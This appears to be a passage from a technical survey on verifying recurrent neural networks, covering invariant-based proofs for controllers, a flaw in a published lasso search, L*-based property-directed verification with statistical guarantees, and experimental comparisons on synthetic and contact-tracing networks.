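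On a harder requirement that allowed one signal to point the wrong way, the invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases and exact star sets settled 29, so neither method was better throughout. The runs also had a fixed length. Each invariant covers a phase of any duration, but only while the input stays in its range.

### Starting from the start, or from everything

Hosseini and Lomuscio published the first method for verifying "always" requirements on runs of any length for a controller in a loop with its environment. The method uses the requirement itself as the candidate invariant. It computes the actions the network might take from all environment states that satisfy the requirement, and a MILP solver checks whether one step can lead to a state that violates it. If it cannot, the requirement is proved. Otherwise the pseudocode returns "false", but the requirement may still hold. For example,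 a cart at position 2 with a positive speed satisfies "the position is at most 2" and will violate it at the next step, but the real system may never reach that state.

Hosseini and colleagues (2025) replaced this single attempt with two searches, which their algorithm runs side by side.

The growing search begins with the start states and computes the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a set contains a bad state, the requirement fails. If a set adds nothing to the earlier ones, their union is the smallest invariant and the requirement holds. Confirming that a set adds nothing can take a lot of computation, because the program must show that every state in the set belongs to an earlier one, whereas a refutation needs only one bad state.

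The shrinking search starts with all possible states, reachable or not. After each step, it keeps only the states the system could be in after that many steps, starting anywhere. Each set is contained in the previous one, so once a set contains no bad state, every run is safe from that step on. The growing search has already checked the earlier steps.

Property 2 separates the two. The growing search finds two new pairs at every length and never closes. The shrinking search needs three steps:

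| Steps | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| 1 | none | h ≥ 1 | h ≥ 1 | h ≥ 1 | h ≥ 0 |
| 2 | none | none | h ≥ 2 | h ≥ 2 | h ≥ 0 |
| 3 | none | none | none | h ≥ 3 | h ≥ 0 |

After three steps, no bad pair is left. Runs of up to two letters reach only (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, S), (2, 2) and (1, S), which are all safe, so the proof is complete.

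The shrinking search fails if the system can stay in a bad state that no real run reaches. For example, a pole that has fallen over stays down. If the set of all possible states includes fallen poles, every later set does too, however good the controller is.

The published pseudocode tests the sets only from step 1 on, so a system that starts in a bad state and leaves it immediately could pass. An implementation has to test the start states too.

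### Balancing a pole forever

Hosseini and colleagues tried the two searches on Cart Pole, in which a network pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The requirement was that the pole's angle is always at most ε and the cart always stays within 1 of the centre. As printed, the formula limits the angle on one side only. They trained three networks, allowed up to nine steps of search, and stopped each run after 10,000 seconds. Bound propagation settled none of these cases, so all the results come from the exact MILP encoding. These are the run times in seconds, with the search that found an invariant and its depth:

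| Recurrent units | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 32 | 41.3 (growing, 3) | timeout | 7,571.2 | timeout |
| two layers of 16 | 9.8 (shrinking, 1) | 5.3 (shrinking, 1) | 9.3 (shrinking, 1) | 11.7 (growing, 2) |

For every ε, the 16-unit network violated the requirement and the two-layer network satisfied it. The two-layer network therefore keeps the pole balanced indefinitely in the model. The solver reached both results in seconds, much faster than many of the ten-step proofs for Lunar Lander. Running time depends on how soon a search closes, and for the 32-unit network the solver often timed out before that happened.

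Some of these results are inconsistent. The sets in the growing search do not depend on ε, so if the search closed at step 3 for the 32-unit network with the strictest limit, it should also have closed at step 3 for the other three limits, and the requirement should hold for them too. Similarly, a set that is safe for π/40 is also safe for π/10, so the shrinking search should have ended at depth 1 in the last column of the two-layer network. A depth of 1 is itself surprising, because the cart's position ranges from −4.8 to 4.8 and one push cannot bring a resting cart from 4.8 to within 1 of the centre. The search may have started from a smaller set, or the columns may have used different approximations of the physics. The experiments need to be rerun before anyone relies on the verdicts.

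An invariant can handle the error from approximating the physics better than a step-by-step proof can. If the engineer knows the largest error the approximation makes in one step, the checker can treat that error as an additional disturbance. A set that stays closed under every such disturbance is also an invariant of the original system, so the error does not accumulate over time. Hosseini and colleagues did not include a margin for this error.

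### Why "eventually" needs a loop

A finite run is enough to refute an "always" requirement. Refuting "the pendulum eventually stands upright" takes an infinite run, so a checker needs a finite description of that run.

A lasso is such a description, made up of a path from the start to some state and a cycle from that state back to itself. No state on the path or the cycle meets the goal. If the environment repeats its reactions, the system goes round the cycle forever. The repeated state must include the network's hidden state, since a pendulum in the same position may receive a different push if the hidden state has changed.

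An "eventually" requirement can be simpler to prove. If the checker shows that every run reaches the goal within k steps, the requirement holds and no lasso is necessary.

### A flaw in the printed lasso search

Hosseini and colleagues use sets of states to search for lassos. They begin with the start states that do not meet the goal. At each step, they compute the successors of the current set and remove those that meet the goal. If the new set overlaps with any earlier one, the algorithm reports a lasso and declares the requirement violated.

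This test is wrong. Consider a system with two start states, A and B. A leads to C, B leads to D, D leads to C, and C leads to the goal, where the system stays.

| Steps | Run from A | Run from B | Set without the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | A, B |
| 1 | C | D | C, D |
| 2 | goal | C | C |
| 3 | goal | goal | empty |

The sets at steps 1 and 2 both contain C, so the algorithm reports a violation. But one run is at C after one step and the other after two, and both reach the goal without repeating a state.

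The published proof takes a state that lies in both sets and assumes that a single run passes through it at both times. But membership in the sets guarantees only that some run reaches the state at the first time and some run, possibly a different one, reaches it at the second.

Such false alarms are not rare. Suppose a cart without memory starts between 1 and 2 metres from its goal and moves half a metre closer at each step. After one step it is between 0.5 and 1.5 metres away, which overlaps with the starting range, so the algorithm reports a lasso even though the cart always arrives. False alarms should be less common in a system with an RNN, because the two runs must also agree in every hidden unit.

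The fix is to search for a single run in which the full states at steps t′ and t are equal and no state up to t meets the goal. The solver can do this because it already has variables for the state at every step. For A and B, it would find no such run. Zhang and Xu's pair sets contain a similar link, but to find lassos they would also have to store the hidden state and rule out visits to the goal in between.

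It is unclear whether the experiments used the faulty test or a correct one. Hosseini and Lomuscio describe the tool in their public code repository, *Vern*, as a verifier for LTL requirements on networks with memory, but the front page does not document the lasso search.

The question matters for the Pendulum experiment, in which a network swings a pendulum up from an uncertain starting position. The pendulum's height was required to eventually reach 1 − ε, for four values of ε from 0.15 to 0.01, with up to 20 steps of search. Checks took 32 to 183 seconds for the 10-unit network and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for the 20-unit network. For a network with two layers of 10 units, the check took 8,626 seconds at ε = 0.15 and timed out for the other three values. Any "satisfied" verdict comes from the bounded check, so the flaw does not affect it, but a "violated" verdict is reliable only if the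 program found a loop within one run.

### Runs that never repeat

Even a correct lasso search can miss violations when the state is real-valued. In a finite-state system, an infinite run must revisit some state, so every violated "eventually" requirement has a lasso. But suppose a real number x starts at 1 and halves at every step, and the requirement is that x eventually reaches 0. The run never reaches 0 and never repeats a value, so it violates the requirement without having a lasso.

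The set of all positive numbers is an invariant that settles this case. It contains the start, halving a positive number always gives another, and 0 is not in the set. Hosseini and colleagues allow invariants for this purpose, since proving "always not φ" refutes "eventually φ". But this works only if every run avoids the goal. If some runs reach it and another avoids it without repeating a state, neither method gives an answer.

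The requirement is false for real numbers but true for the program, because x becomes exactly 0 after 150 halvings in standard 32-bit floating point.

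## Learning an automaton from the network and checking it against the property

Property-directed verification (PDV) only needs to run the network on a word and read the verdict, whereas solvers and invariant searches need the network's weights to turn its update function into constraints. PDV uses these verdicts to learn a surrogate automaton, a DFA that it checks against the property in place of the network. It works the same way for an Elman network, an LSTM or any other yes-or-no classifier over a finite alphabet, and it tests the deployed program, including its rounding errors.

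### Angluin's L* algorithm

PDV learns with L*, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. L* learns an unknown regular language from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given word is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly the language and, if not, returns a counterexample, a word on which the two differ.

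L* relies on the fact that two words can share a state of the DFA if no continuation distinguishes them. It keeps a list of access words, one for each state it has found, and a list of test words, which are the continuations it has tried. It builds a table with a row for each access word and each access word extended by one letter, and a column for each test word. Each cell records the answer for the row's word followed by the column's test word. For now, L* treats words with the same row as leading to the same state.

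If an extended word has a row that no access word has, it represents a new state, and L* adds it to the access words. Once no such rows are left, L* can build a DFA whose states are the access words. Reading a letter leads from an access word to the one with the same row as the extended word, and a state is accepting if its access word is in the language.

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) uses as an example the language of all words that repeat ab any number of times, including zero. L* starts with the empty word as its only access word and only test word. The empty word is in the language and a is not, so a becomes a second state. The words b and aa are outside the language, like a, and ab is in it, like the empty word, so L* adds no more states. The first draft of the automaton therefore treats b like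 a and wrongly accepts bb, because the first b leads to the state of a and the second leads back to the start.

Suppose the equivalence query returns bb. L* now looks for the place where the draft went wrong by replacing the beginning of the word with the access word the draft assigned to it. The word bb is not in the language, but replacing the first b with a gives ab, which is. So a and b are different states, and the continuation b separates them. L* adds b to both lists and fills in the table again:

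| Word | Followed by nothing | Followed by b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | start |
| a | no | yes | a |
| b | no | no | b |
| aa | no | no | b |
| ab | yes | no | start |
| ba | no | no | b |
| bb | no | no | b |

This gives a correct DFA with three states. Once a word reaches state b, the DFA rejects it and all its extensions. L* needed two equivalence queries and membership queries on 11 different words.

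The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, which present this version of L*, also bound the number of queries. Let m be the number of states of the smallest DFA for the language. Words that lead to the same state have the same row, so L* never has more than m access words. Every counterexample adds at least one, so m equivalence queries are enough. For an alphabet of s letters and counterexamples of at most n letters, L* needs at most m²(1 + s) + m·log₂ n membership queries. With 30 states, five letters and counterexamples of up to 100 letters, this bound is about 5,600.

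Running an RNN once on a word answers a membership query. But no algorithm can answer every equivalence query, because comparing a network with a DFA that rejects every word would decide whether the network accepts any word, which is undecidable. Every method for learning a DFA from an RNN therefore needs a substitute for the equivalence query, and the methods differ most in the substitute they use.

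### Black-box checking

PDV takes its overall structure from *Black Box Checking* by Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999). They had in mind a customer who must test a system, such as a telephone switch, without access to its design. The customer can reset the system and feed it inputs, and knows an upper bound n on its number of states.

One option is to learn the whole system first and then check the finished model. Peled and colleagues considered this wasteful. If the requirement is that an error signal never occurs, there is no reason to wait for a complete model before looking for the signal. Their method checks every draft that L* produces:

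- If the draft contains a run that breaks the requirement, the tester tries that run on the real system. Either the system breaks the requirement too, or the run shows L* a mistake in the draft.
- If the draft contains no such run, the tester compares it with the system by a systematic series of tests. The series first assumes that the system has as many states as the draft, then one more, and so on up to n.

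With a correct bound n, the result is exact, but the last series of tests can be enormous. For a system that satisfies the requirement and has l states, the number of tests grows with p^(n − l + 1), where p is the number of letters. With five letters and a bound 20 states too high, this factor is about 480 trillion.

Peled and colleagues prove that every other testing method also grows exponentially in the worst case. Their example is a combination lock, a machine that returns to its start after any wrong letter and reaches its last state only after one exact sequence. A tester who has not tried that sequence cannot distinguish the lock from a machine without that last state. They call such machines pathological and show that, for almost all randomly built machines, testing finds an existing error in polynomial time.

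Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* that many later users of the method dropped the early checks and applied the model checker only to the final draft. They measured how many extra queries this takes on 77 models of real network protocols and industrial controllers. For 118 violations in systems that L*-style learning could learn completely, checking every draft found the violation with an average of 3% of the queries that full learning took. On systems that satisfied at least one requirement, running the whole procedure to the end took an average of 92%. Early checks therefore save many queries when finding errors but few when confirming that there are none. These systems are finite-state machines with at most a few thousand states, so the percentages may not carry over to RNNs.

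### The PDV algorithm

For an RNN, the bound n is useless, because even a network with finite precision has far too many states. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore replaced the systematic tests with random ones. PDV takes the network R, the property automaton A and two small numbers, ε and γ, which set the strength of the statistical guarantee. It then repeats these steps:

1. L* makes membership queries to the network until it has a draft DFA, H.
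2. A model checker searches the product of H and A for a word that H accepts and A rejects.
3. If there is such a word w, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts w, the program reports w as a counterexample and stops.
4. If the network rejects w, the counterexample is spurious. The draft is wrong about w, so L* uses w to refine it, and the program returns to step 1.
5. If the search in step 2 finds nothing, the program draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If it finds one, L* uses it to refine the draft, and the program returns to step 1.
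6. If the random words include no such mismatch, the program reports "property satisfied".

Step 2 is fast, since 30 states in H and 10 in A give only 300 pairs to search.

Step 5 is weaker than an equivalence query because it looks only for words that the network R accepts and H rejects. A word that H accepts and R rejects makes H inaccurate, but it can't cause a violation to be missed. The proof needs only L(R) ⊆ L(H), which together with L(H) ⊆ L(A) from step 2 gives L(R) ⊆ L(A).

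In step 5, a random word that the network accepts and H rejects is already a violation if A rejects it too. The published pseudocode passes the word to L* without this easy check, so the program has to find the error later, through the next drafts. Pellen and colleagues avoid the same delay with a runtime monitor that compares every query with the specification as soon as the system responds.

### Three drafts for the counter network

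The one-unit counter keeps a running surplus of a's, never below 0, and accepts when it is at most 2. Property 1 forbids it to accept a word that contains aaa. PDV finds the violation with its third draft:

| Draft | States | Accepts | Bad word in the draft | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | every word | aaa | rejects |
| 2 | 2 | every word | aaa | rejects |
| 3 | 4 | words with a capped count of at most 2 | aaab | accepts |

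The network accepts the empty word, a and b, so L* first builds a draft with one state, which accepts every word, including aaa. The network rejects aaa, so this counterexample is spurious. L* uses it to find that the continuation aa separates the word a from the empty word, and adds a second state. Both states are accepting, so the second draft still accepts every word, and aaa is again a counterexample.

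This time L* finds that the continuation a separates aa from a. The word aaa then has its own row, in which every answer is no, and becomes a fourth state. The third draft counts like the network, but only up to 3. After aaa it is in its rejecting state, and one b takes it back to the accepting state for aa. The model checker therefore returns aaab as a candidate, the network accepts it, and PDV reports it.

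The run makes membership queries on 19 different words and uses no random sampling. A runtime monitor would have ended the run slightly earlier, because L* tests aaab while filling in the table for the third draft.

The draft also helps find more errors of the same kind. Khmelnitsky and colleagues look for loops in the product of H and A along the path of the counterexample, and test on the network whether repeating a loop gives further counterexamples. After aaab, the third draft can read ab and return to the same state. The network also returns to its old value, so it accepts aaabab, aaababab and so on, all of which contain aaa. Some of the draft's loops are not loops in the network. The draft can read extra a's after aaa without changing state, but the network's counter keeps rising, so the network rejects aaaab. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a pattern a "faulty flow" if more than 20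 of the first 100 repetitions are real counterexamples.

### Termination

Property 2 requires every accepted word without a b to have at most two letters. Checking it leads to the same three drafts. The first two accept aaa, which the network rejects. Every word of three or more letters that the third accepts contains a b, so PDV moves on to random sampling.

The sampling can never find a word that the network accepts and the draft rejects. The draft's count is never higher than the network's, so whenever the network's count is at most 2, the draft's is too, and both accept. PDV therefore correctly reports "satisfied". The draft is not equivalent to the network, since it accepts aaaab and the network doesn't. If PDV required equivalence and always got exact answers, it would run forever on this network, because every DFA can count only up to a fixed limit. PDV can stop with a four-state draft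 because its check is one-sided.

PDV doesn't always terminate, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge. L* is guaranteed to terminate only if the language is regular, and the languages of RNNs often aren't. Each refinement adds at least one state to the draft automaton, and the algorithm doesn't limit the number of refinements.

Mayr and Yovine proposed Bounded L*, which always terminates, in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*. The user sets a maximum number of states and a maximum query length. When the algorithm exceeds either limit, it returns its current draft automaton, even if that draft failed its last comparison with the network. The number of mismatches in that comparison still gives an upper bound on the draft's error. Zuurmond's bachelor's thesis, *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks* (2024), also evaluated L* with a statistical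 guarantee on RNNs trained on regular and context-free languages.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compare PDV with extraction followed by model checking (AAMC), which checks such a DFA against the property once, at the end. If the DFA violates the property, the word reported as a counterexample may be spurious, and AAMC has no step to repair the DFA. AAMC also spends effort on parts of the network's behaviour that are irrelevant to the property.

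### Extraction from hidden states

Another substitute for the equivalence query uses the network's hidden states. Researchers in the 1990s divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as one state. This worked for networks with 8 hidden units, but with 600, even two intervals per unit give 2^600 combinations.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) starts with a single region that contains all hidden states and splits it only when evidence requires it. The method treats the regions as the states of a second automaton, which it explores alongside the L* draft. Two kinds of conflict can occur between the two automata.

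In the simpler case, the exploration reaches a hidden state where the network and the draft automaton classify the input word differently. That word is a counterexample for L*.

In the other kind, two words lead to the same region but to different states of the draft. Those two states must differ on some continuation, so the program appends it to both words and runs the network on the results. If the draft is wrong about either extended word, L* gets a counterexample. If the draft is right about both, the network also gives them different results, so the region is too large. The program then splits the region by training a support vector machine, a small classifier, to separate the two hidden states. Each split adds exactly one region.

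This method checks every counterexample on the network, so each one it returns is a real disagreement between the draft automaton and the network. Agreement between the two automata proves much less because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, both could be wrong about the network in the same way.

This can happen with the counter network. The basic procedure starts with one region and a one-state draft that accepts every word. It compares verdicts on a, b and the empty word, finds no conflict and stops, although the network rejects aaa. Giving the procedure one rejected word at the start would prevent this. PDV starts with the same draft but finds aaa through the property.

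Weiss and colleagues had to set time or size limits on extraction, because for some networks it can take very long and produce a DFA with more than 30,000 states. When extraction reaches a limit, they return the latest L* draft. Their method gives no ε or γ, so a user who checks the resulting DFA against a property has no bound on the probability of a violation. The method still found errors in networks with 100% accuracy on both their training and test data.

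### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn the set of violations, L(R) \ L(A), instead of the network's language. A membership query returns "yes" if the network accepts the word and the requirement forbids it. Every "yes" is therefore a real counterexample, so spurious ones cannot cause a false alarm.

This design also needs no property automaton. The program only has to check individual words, so the requirement can be non-regular, for example that all brackets match, or can even be another neural network. If there are violations, the user gets some examples and a DFA that approximately describes them all.

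The method is weak at finding the first violation. Until L* finds one, every entry in its table is "no", and its draft is a single state that rejects everything, which doesn't help locate a violation. Apart from the empty word and the single letters, the method relies on the random words of the first equivalence test, and if none of them is a violation, it reports that the property holds. It is therefore about as good at detecting an error as plain random sampling. PDV can do better because it also learns from words that the network classifies correctly. In the counter example, the correct rejection of aaa led it to aaab.

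### What the two verdicts guarantee

A counterexample from PDV is a definite violation, because the program has checked that the network accepts the word and A rejects it. The answer "satisfied" has a statistical guarantee. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − γ, a word drawn from the distribution that the program samples violates the property with probability below ε.

By default, the program picks every letter with equal probability and stops before each new letter with a fixed probability p. A word of n letters from an alphabet of s letters then has probability (1/s)^n · (1 − p)^n · p, and the average length is 1/p − 1, or nine letters when p = 0.1.

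The proof takes two steps. First, the final draft satisfies L(H) ⊆ L(A), so any word that the network accepts and A rejects is also one that H rejects. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the probability of a mismatch in step 5. Second, suppose mismatches have a probability of at least ε. A single random word then misses them with probability at most 1 − ε, and N independent words all miss them with probability at most

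(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN).

This is at most γ if N is at least ln(1/γ)/ε. The main experiments use ε = γ = 0.0005, so N must be at least about 15,200 words.

The pseudocode uses a much larger number, ln(2/γ)/(2ε²), which comes from Hoeffding's inequality and gives about 16.6 million words with the same values. Hoeffding's inequality is for estimating a probability to within ±ε, whatever its true value. PDV has the easier task of detecting whether a mismatch occurs at all. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore used a smaller count inside PDV for their experiments. For the first test it was about 16,600 words, exactly a thousandth of the Hoeffding count at these settings.

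Khmelnitsky and colleagues swapped ε and γ in the formula for the number of words in their first version. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues give the correct count in the algorithm in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, but the proof in the 2022 journal version still has the two swapped. The swap makes no difference when ε and γ are equal, but with ε = 0.0005 and γ = 0.01 it gives about 41,000 words instead of 10.6 million. That is too few for the Hoeffding argument, though more than the simpler bound requires.

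The confidence applies to the procedure, not to a particular network. If violations had a probability of at least ε, the procedure would report "satisfied" with probability at most γ. This doesn't mean that a network with this verdict has a 99.95% chance of having a violation probability below ε, since that chance also depends on how common networks with higher violation probabilities are.

Random sampling gives the same guarantee as PDV if it tests the network directly against the property A with enough words. Learning a draft automaton therefore makes PDV better at finding violations before it reaches a "satisfied" verdict, but doesn't make that verdict any stronger.

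### Why later tests need more words

PDV may run step 5 many times, because it samples again whenever a refined draft passes the check against A. It stops at the first test that finds no mismatch, so each test adds another chance of a false "satisfied". If each test can fail this way with probability 0.0005, the probability of a false "satisfied" over 100 tests could be as high as 5%.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, dealt with this when replacing equivalence queries with random samples. The number of samples rises from test to test, so that the failure probabilities add up to no more than γ. In the version that Khmelnitsky and colleagues use, test number i has

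(ln(1/γ) + i·ln 2)/ε

words. Substituting this for N in e^(−εN) gives γ/2^i. The first test can fail with probability γ/2, the next with γ/4, and so on. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the total is at most γ however many tests there are. For ε = γ = 0.0005, the counts are:

| Test | Words | Failure probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,600 | γ/2 |
| 2 | 18,000 | γ/4 |
| 10 | 29,100 | γ/1,024 |
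| 100 | 153,800 | γ/2^100 |

Each test needs about 1,400 more words than the one before. Together, 100 tests need at most 8.5 million words, about half as many as a single Hoeffding test, and each test can stop at its first mismatch.

The published proof of the guarantee considers only the last test and ignores the chance of failure in earlier tests. This is harmless with the Hoeffding count, because a test of 16.6 million words has a chance of about 10^−3,600 of missing a mismatch probability of 0.0005. With the smaller count, the number of words must increase from one test to the next. Mayr and colleagues use i·ln(2/γ)/ε words in test i, which increases faster than necessary. Their first test also has 16,600 words, but their second has 33,200.

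The same calculation can be adapted to a draft automaton that failed its last test, as in bounded L*. If the draft disagreed with the network on 10 of 16,600 words, Mayr and colleagues' formula would bound its error at about 0.0054, compared with 0.00046 with no disagreements. The bound is conservative, since the observed disagreement rate is only 0.0006.

### Violations that sampling misses

A violation probability below 0.0005 still leaves room for many errors. Take five letters and a stopping probability of 0.1. A particular word of 11 letters has probability

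0.2^11 · 0.9^11 · 0.1 ≈ 6.4 · 10^−10,

or about 6 in 10 billion. The network could accept more than 700,000 forbidden words of this length and still have a violation probability below 0.0005. If it accepts only one, the 16,600 words of the first test have a chance of about 1 in 94,000 of including it, and even the Hoeffding count has a chance of only about 1%.

A smaller ε helps little, because the program would have to draw about 12 billion words to detect one such word with the same confidence. Going through all 61 million words of up to 11 letters would be much quicker.

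The guarantee leaves a bigger gap for long words. Only about 0.046% of the random words have 73 or more letters, which is less than ε, so a network could accept every forbidden word of that length and still meet the guarantee. Lowering the stopping probability shifts the sample towards longer words but makes each short word rarer.

The distribution may also differ greatly from the inputs found in real use. Random sequences of XML tags are almost never valid documents, so a low violation rate on them may be a poor guide to the rate on documents people write. The argument works for any distribution if the words are drawn from it independently. A user with many real inputs could sample from those instead, and ε would then apply to similar inputs.

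Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tried more targeted ways of choosing words. One method generates both accepted and rejected words from the current draft and tries to avoid repeats. Another searches the tree of all words and prefers those for which the network's output is close to its threshold of 0.5. These methods may find mismatches sooner, but the second does not draw words independently, so the calculation above does not apply to its "satisfied" verdicts. Avoiding repeats also weakens the argument for the first method's verdicts. A user who wants both a faster search and the statistical guarantee could search with a targeted method and run an ordinary random test at the end.

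Learning can find some violations that are too rare for sampling, because L* and the model checker construct specific words to test instead of drawing them at random. This only helps if the network's verdicts on other words give some indication of the error. A network that accepts one forbidden word of 11 letters and is correct on every other word is like Peled and colleagues' combination lock. Any method that only runs the network may have to try nearly all 49 million words of that length to find the forbidden one.

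## Experiments comparing property-directed verification with sampling and extraction

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared PDV with AAMC, which extracts a full DFA before checking it, and with plain random testing of the network against the property, which they call statistical model checking (SMC). PDV was faster than both and found much shorter counterexamples than SMC, but SMC found more violations.

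Khmelnitsky and colleagues published the main results in September 2020, in the first version of the work. They added the robustness tests in 2021 and a comparison of sampling methods in 2022.

### Thirty networks and 138 properties

Khmelnitsky and colleagues started each benchmark with a random DFA of at most 30 states over five letters. They labelled random words by whether the DFA accepted them and trained an LSTM on these words. If the LSTM's accuracy on the training words was not above 95%, they started again. The LSTM's size depended on the DFA, and a 30-state DFA led to four layers of 600 hidden units.

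Each property was the training DFA with some of its rejecting states made accepting, so it allowed every word that the DFA accepts and some others. A network that reproduced its DFA perfectly would satisfy all such properties, so every violation is an error in learning. Thirty networks with up to five properties each gave 138 problems. The experiments used ε = γ = 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes per run.

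| Method | Average time (s) | Violations found | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to the network | Average states in final DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMC | 92 | 122 | 111 | 286,063 | none |
| AAMC | 444 | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 | 319 |
| PDV | 21 | 109 | 11 | 28,318 | 26 |

Property-directed verification (PDV) needed less than a quarter of the time and a tenth of the queries that statistical model checking (SMC) did, and its counterexamples were a tenth as long. But SMC found violations of at least 13 properties for which PDV found none. The networks violate at least 122 of the 138 properties, but the exact number is unknown.

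AAMC did badly on every measure except counterexample length. It made 130 times as many queries as PDV, and its DFAs were more than ten times as large as the ones that generated the training data. It also found few counterexamples, probably in part because it cannot recover from a spurious one.

### Why sampling found more violations

The following estimates assume that the averages cover all 138 runs. SMC made about 3,100 queries per second. The published algorithm needs 16.6 million words before it can report "satisfied", which would take about an hour and a half at that speed. The ten-minute limit must therefore have ended all 16 runs in which SMC found nothing. Those runs took 9,600 of SMC's total of roughly 12,700 seconds. The 122 successful runs took only about 25 seconds each, which is close to PDV's average.

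PDV used about 2,900 seconds in total, so at most four of its runs can have reached the time limit. It must therefore have returned "satisfied" for at least nine of the 13 violations it missed.

This is compatible with PDV's guarantee, which allows rare violations. In ten minutes SMC can test almost 1.9 million words, far more than PDV samples in one of its random tests, so it has a good chance of finding a violation that occurs once in several hundred thousand words.

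The comparison of running times is also uneven. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe using the smaller sample count in PDV and AAMC, but not in SMC. Sampling about 15,200 words would give SMC the same guarantee as PDV and take about five seconds. SMC would then be faster than PDV but would miss some of the 122 violations. The published numbers don't show which method would find more violations in that case.

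PDV's short counterexamples are a clearer advantage, since a word of 11 letters is much easier to study than one of 111. However, SMC's counterexamples are long mainly because it samples long words. An average of 111 letters suggests a stopping probability of about 0.01, and a higher probability would give shorter words. SMC's counterexamples could also be shortened the way software testers shorten a failing input, by deleting pieces and checking whether the rest still fails. The comparison doesn't include this step, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain.

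PDV probably also benefits from how the properties were built. Each property has the same states and transitions as the training DFA, so a draft close to the training DFA also fits the property well. An engineer's own requirement could divide the words quite differently, and PDV might then need more drafts. The 138 results are also not independent, because one error in a network can violate several of its properties.

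### Three ways to draw words

PDV's results also depend on how it draws its random words. In 2022, Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran PDV on the synthetic benchmarks with three sampling methods, this time on a laptop with a five-minute limit.

| Source of words | Average time (s) | Violations found | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 89 | 94 | 14,647 |
| Current draft | 37.6 | 109 | 12,857 |
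| Search guided by the network's output | 176.6 | 30 | 34,260 |

Drawing words from the draft was best on all three measures. The count of 109 matches the count in the main experiment, probably by coincidence. The main results are two years older and presumably used random letters, on a faster machine and with twice the time.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude that the third method's preference for words with scores near the threshold of 0.5 does not guide it towards errors. One possible reason is that a network can misclassify words it scores near 0 or 1, which the method tries last.

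Independent work supports using the draft. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Muškardin, 2024), compared equivalence tests on RNNs trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark of seven small regular languages. The networks had two layers of 50 units and 100% accuracy on training and validation data. One test drew random words with a statistical guarantee. Another used the draft to return to known states and explore new paths from them.

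For the third grammar, the correct DFA has five states, and both methods reached it after two counterexamples. The network itself still differed from this DFA on some words:

| | Random words | Guided by the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to refute the five-state DFA | 33,929 | 1,428 |
| Tests for each later counterexample | 20,143 and 30,111 | 4 to 124 |
| States in the last DFA listed | 46 | 431 |

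The first error is the hardest to find. It makes the draft larger, and the larger draft then leads to further errors quickly.

Muškardin also used guided tests to refute a DFA for nested brackets that had passed a random test with an error bound of 0.001 and 99% confidence. The refutation took 166 words on average. Muškardin warns that such guarantees can create a "false sense of security" if the sampled words differ from those in actual use.

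These experiments checked no property and tested for mismatches in both directions. PDV's random test covers only one direction, so the savings for PDV could be smaller.

### Faulty flows

One faulty flow came from the counterexample abcee, which PDV found in a synthetic network. The first four letters, abce, form a loop in the learned DFA, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested abceabcee, abceabceabcee, and so on, up to 100 repetitions of the loop (401 letters). The network accepted all these words, although the property forbids them.

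An automated search then used loops in the product of the learned DFA and the property automaton and found a faulty flow for 81 of PDV's 109 counterexamples.

Such a loop returns the property automaton to the same state, so the property forbids every word in the family, and the tests only need to check whether the network accepts them. The threshold of more than 20 accepted words out of 100 is fairly generous for two reasons. First, the program can try many loops for each counterexample, which raises the chance that one of them passes. Second, when an RNN reads the same letters repeatedly, its hidden state often settles into a cycle. If it accepts or rejects the word after 50 repetitions, it is then likely to do the same after 90, so the 100 tests amount to far fewer independent ones.

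A faulty flow can hint at the cause of an error. The family based on abce suggests that the network fails to retain some information each time it reads those letters, and it provides 100 examples that an engineer can add to the training data. SMC has no automaton, so it has no loops from which to build such a family.

### Networks that recognise contact chains

The most realistic experiment concerned contact tracing. If Anna meets Ben at nine and Ben meets Carla at ten, an infection could pass through these meetings from Anna to Ben to Carla, but not from Carla to Ben to Anna, because Ben meets Anna before he meets Carla. Each person is a letter and each chain of people is a word.

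Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven LSTMs on recorded contacts from places such as a hospital, a high school and a conference. The training data contained possible chains of length 5 to 15 and chains they had broken at random points. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data. The property required any two neighbours in an accepted chain to have met at some time, whatever the order of the meetings.

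All three methods found a violation in every network. The counterexamples from PDV and AAMC always had length 2, and PDV's final DFA always had two states.

| Contact data | SMC: length | SMC: seconds | PDV: seconds | AAMC: seconds | AAMC: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across Kenyan households | 3 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 625 | 328 |
| Within Kenyan households | 2 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 620 | 178 |
| Workplace | 2 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 605 | 111 |
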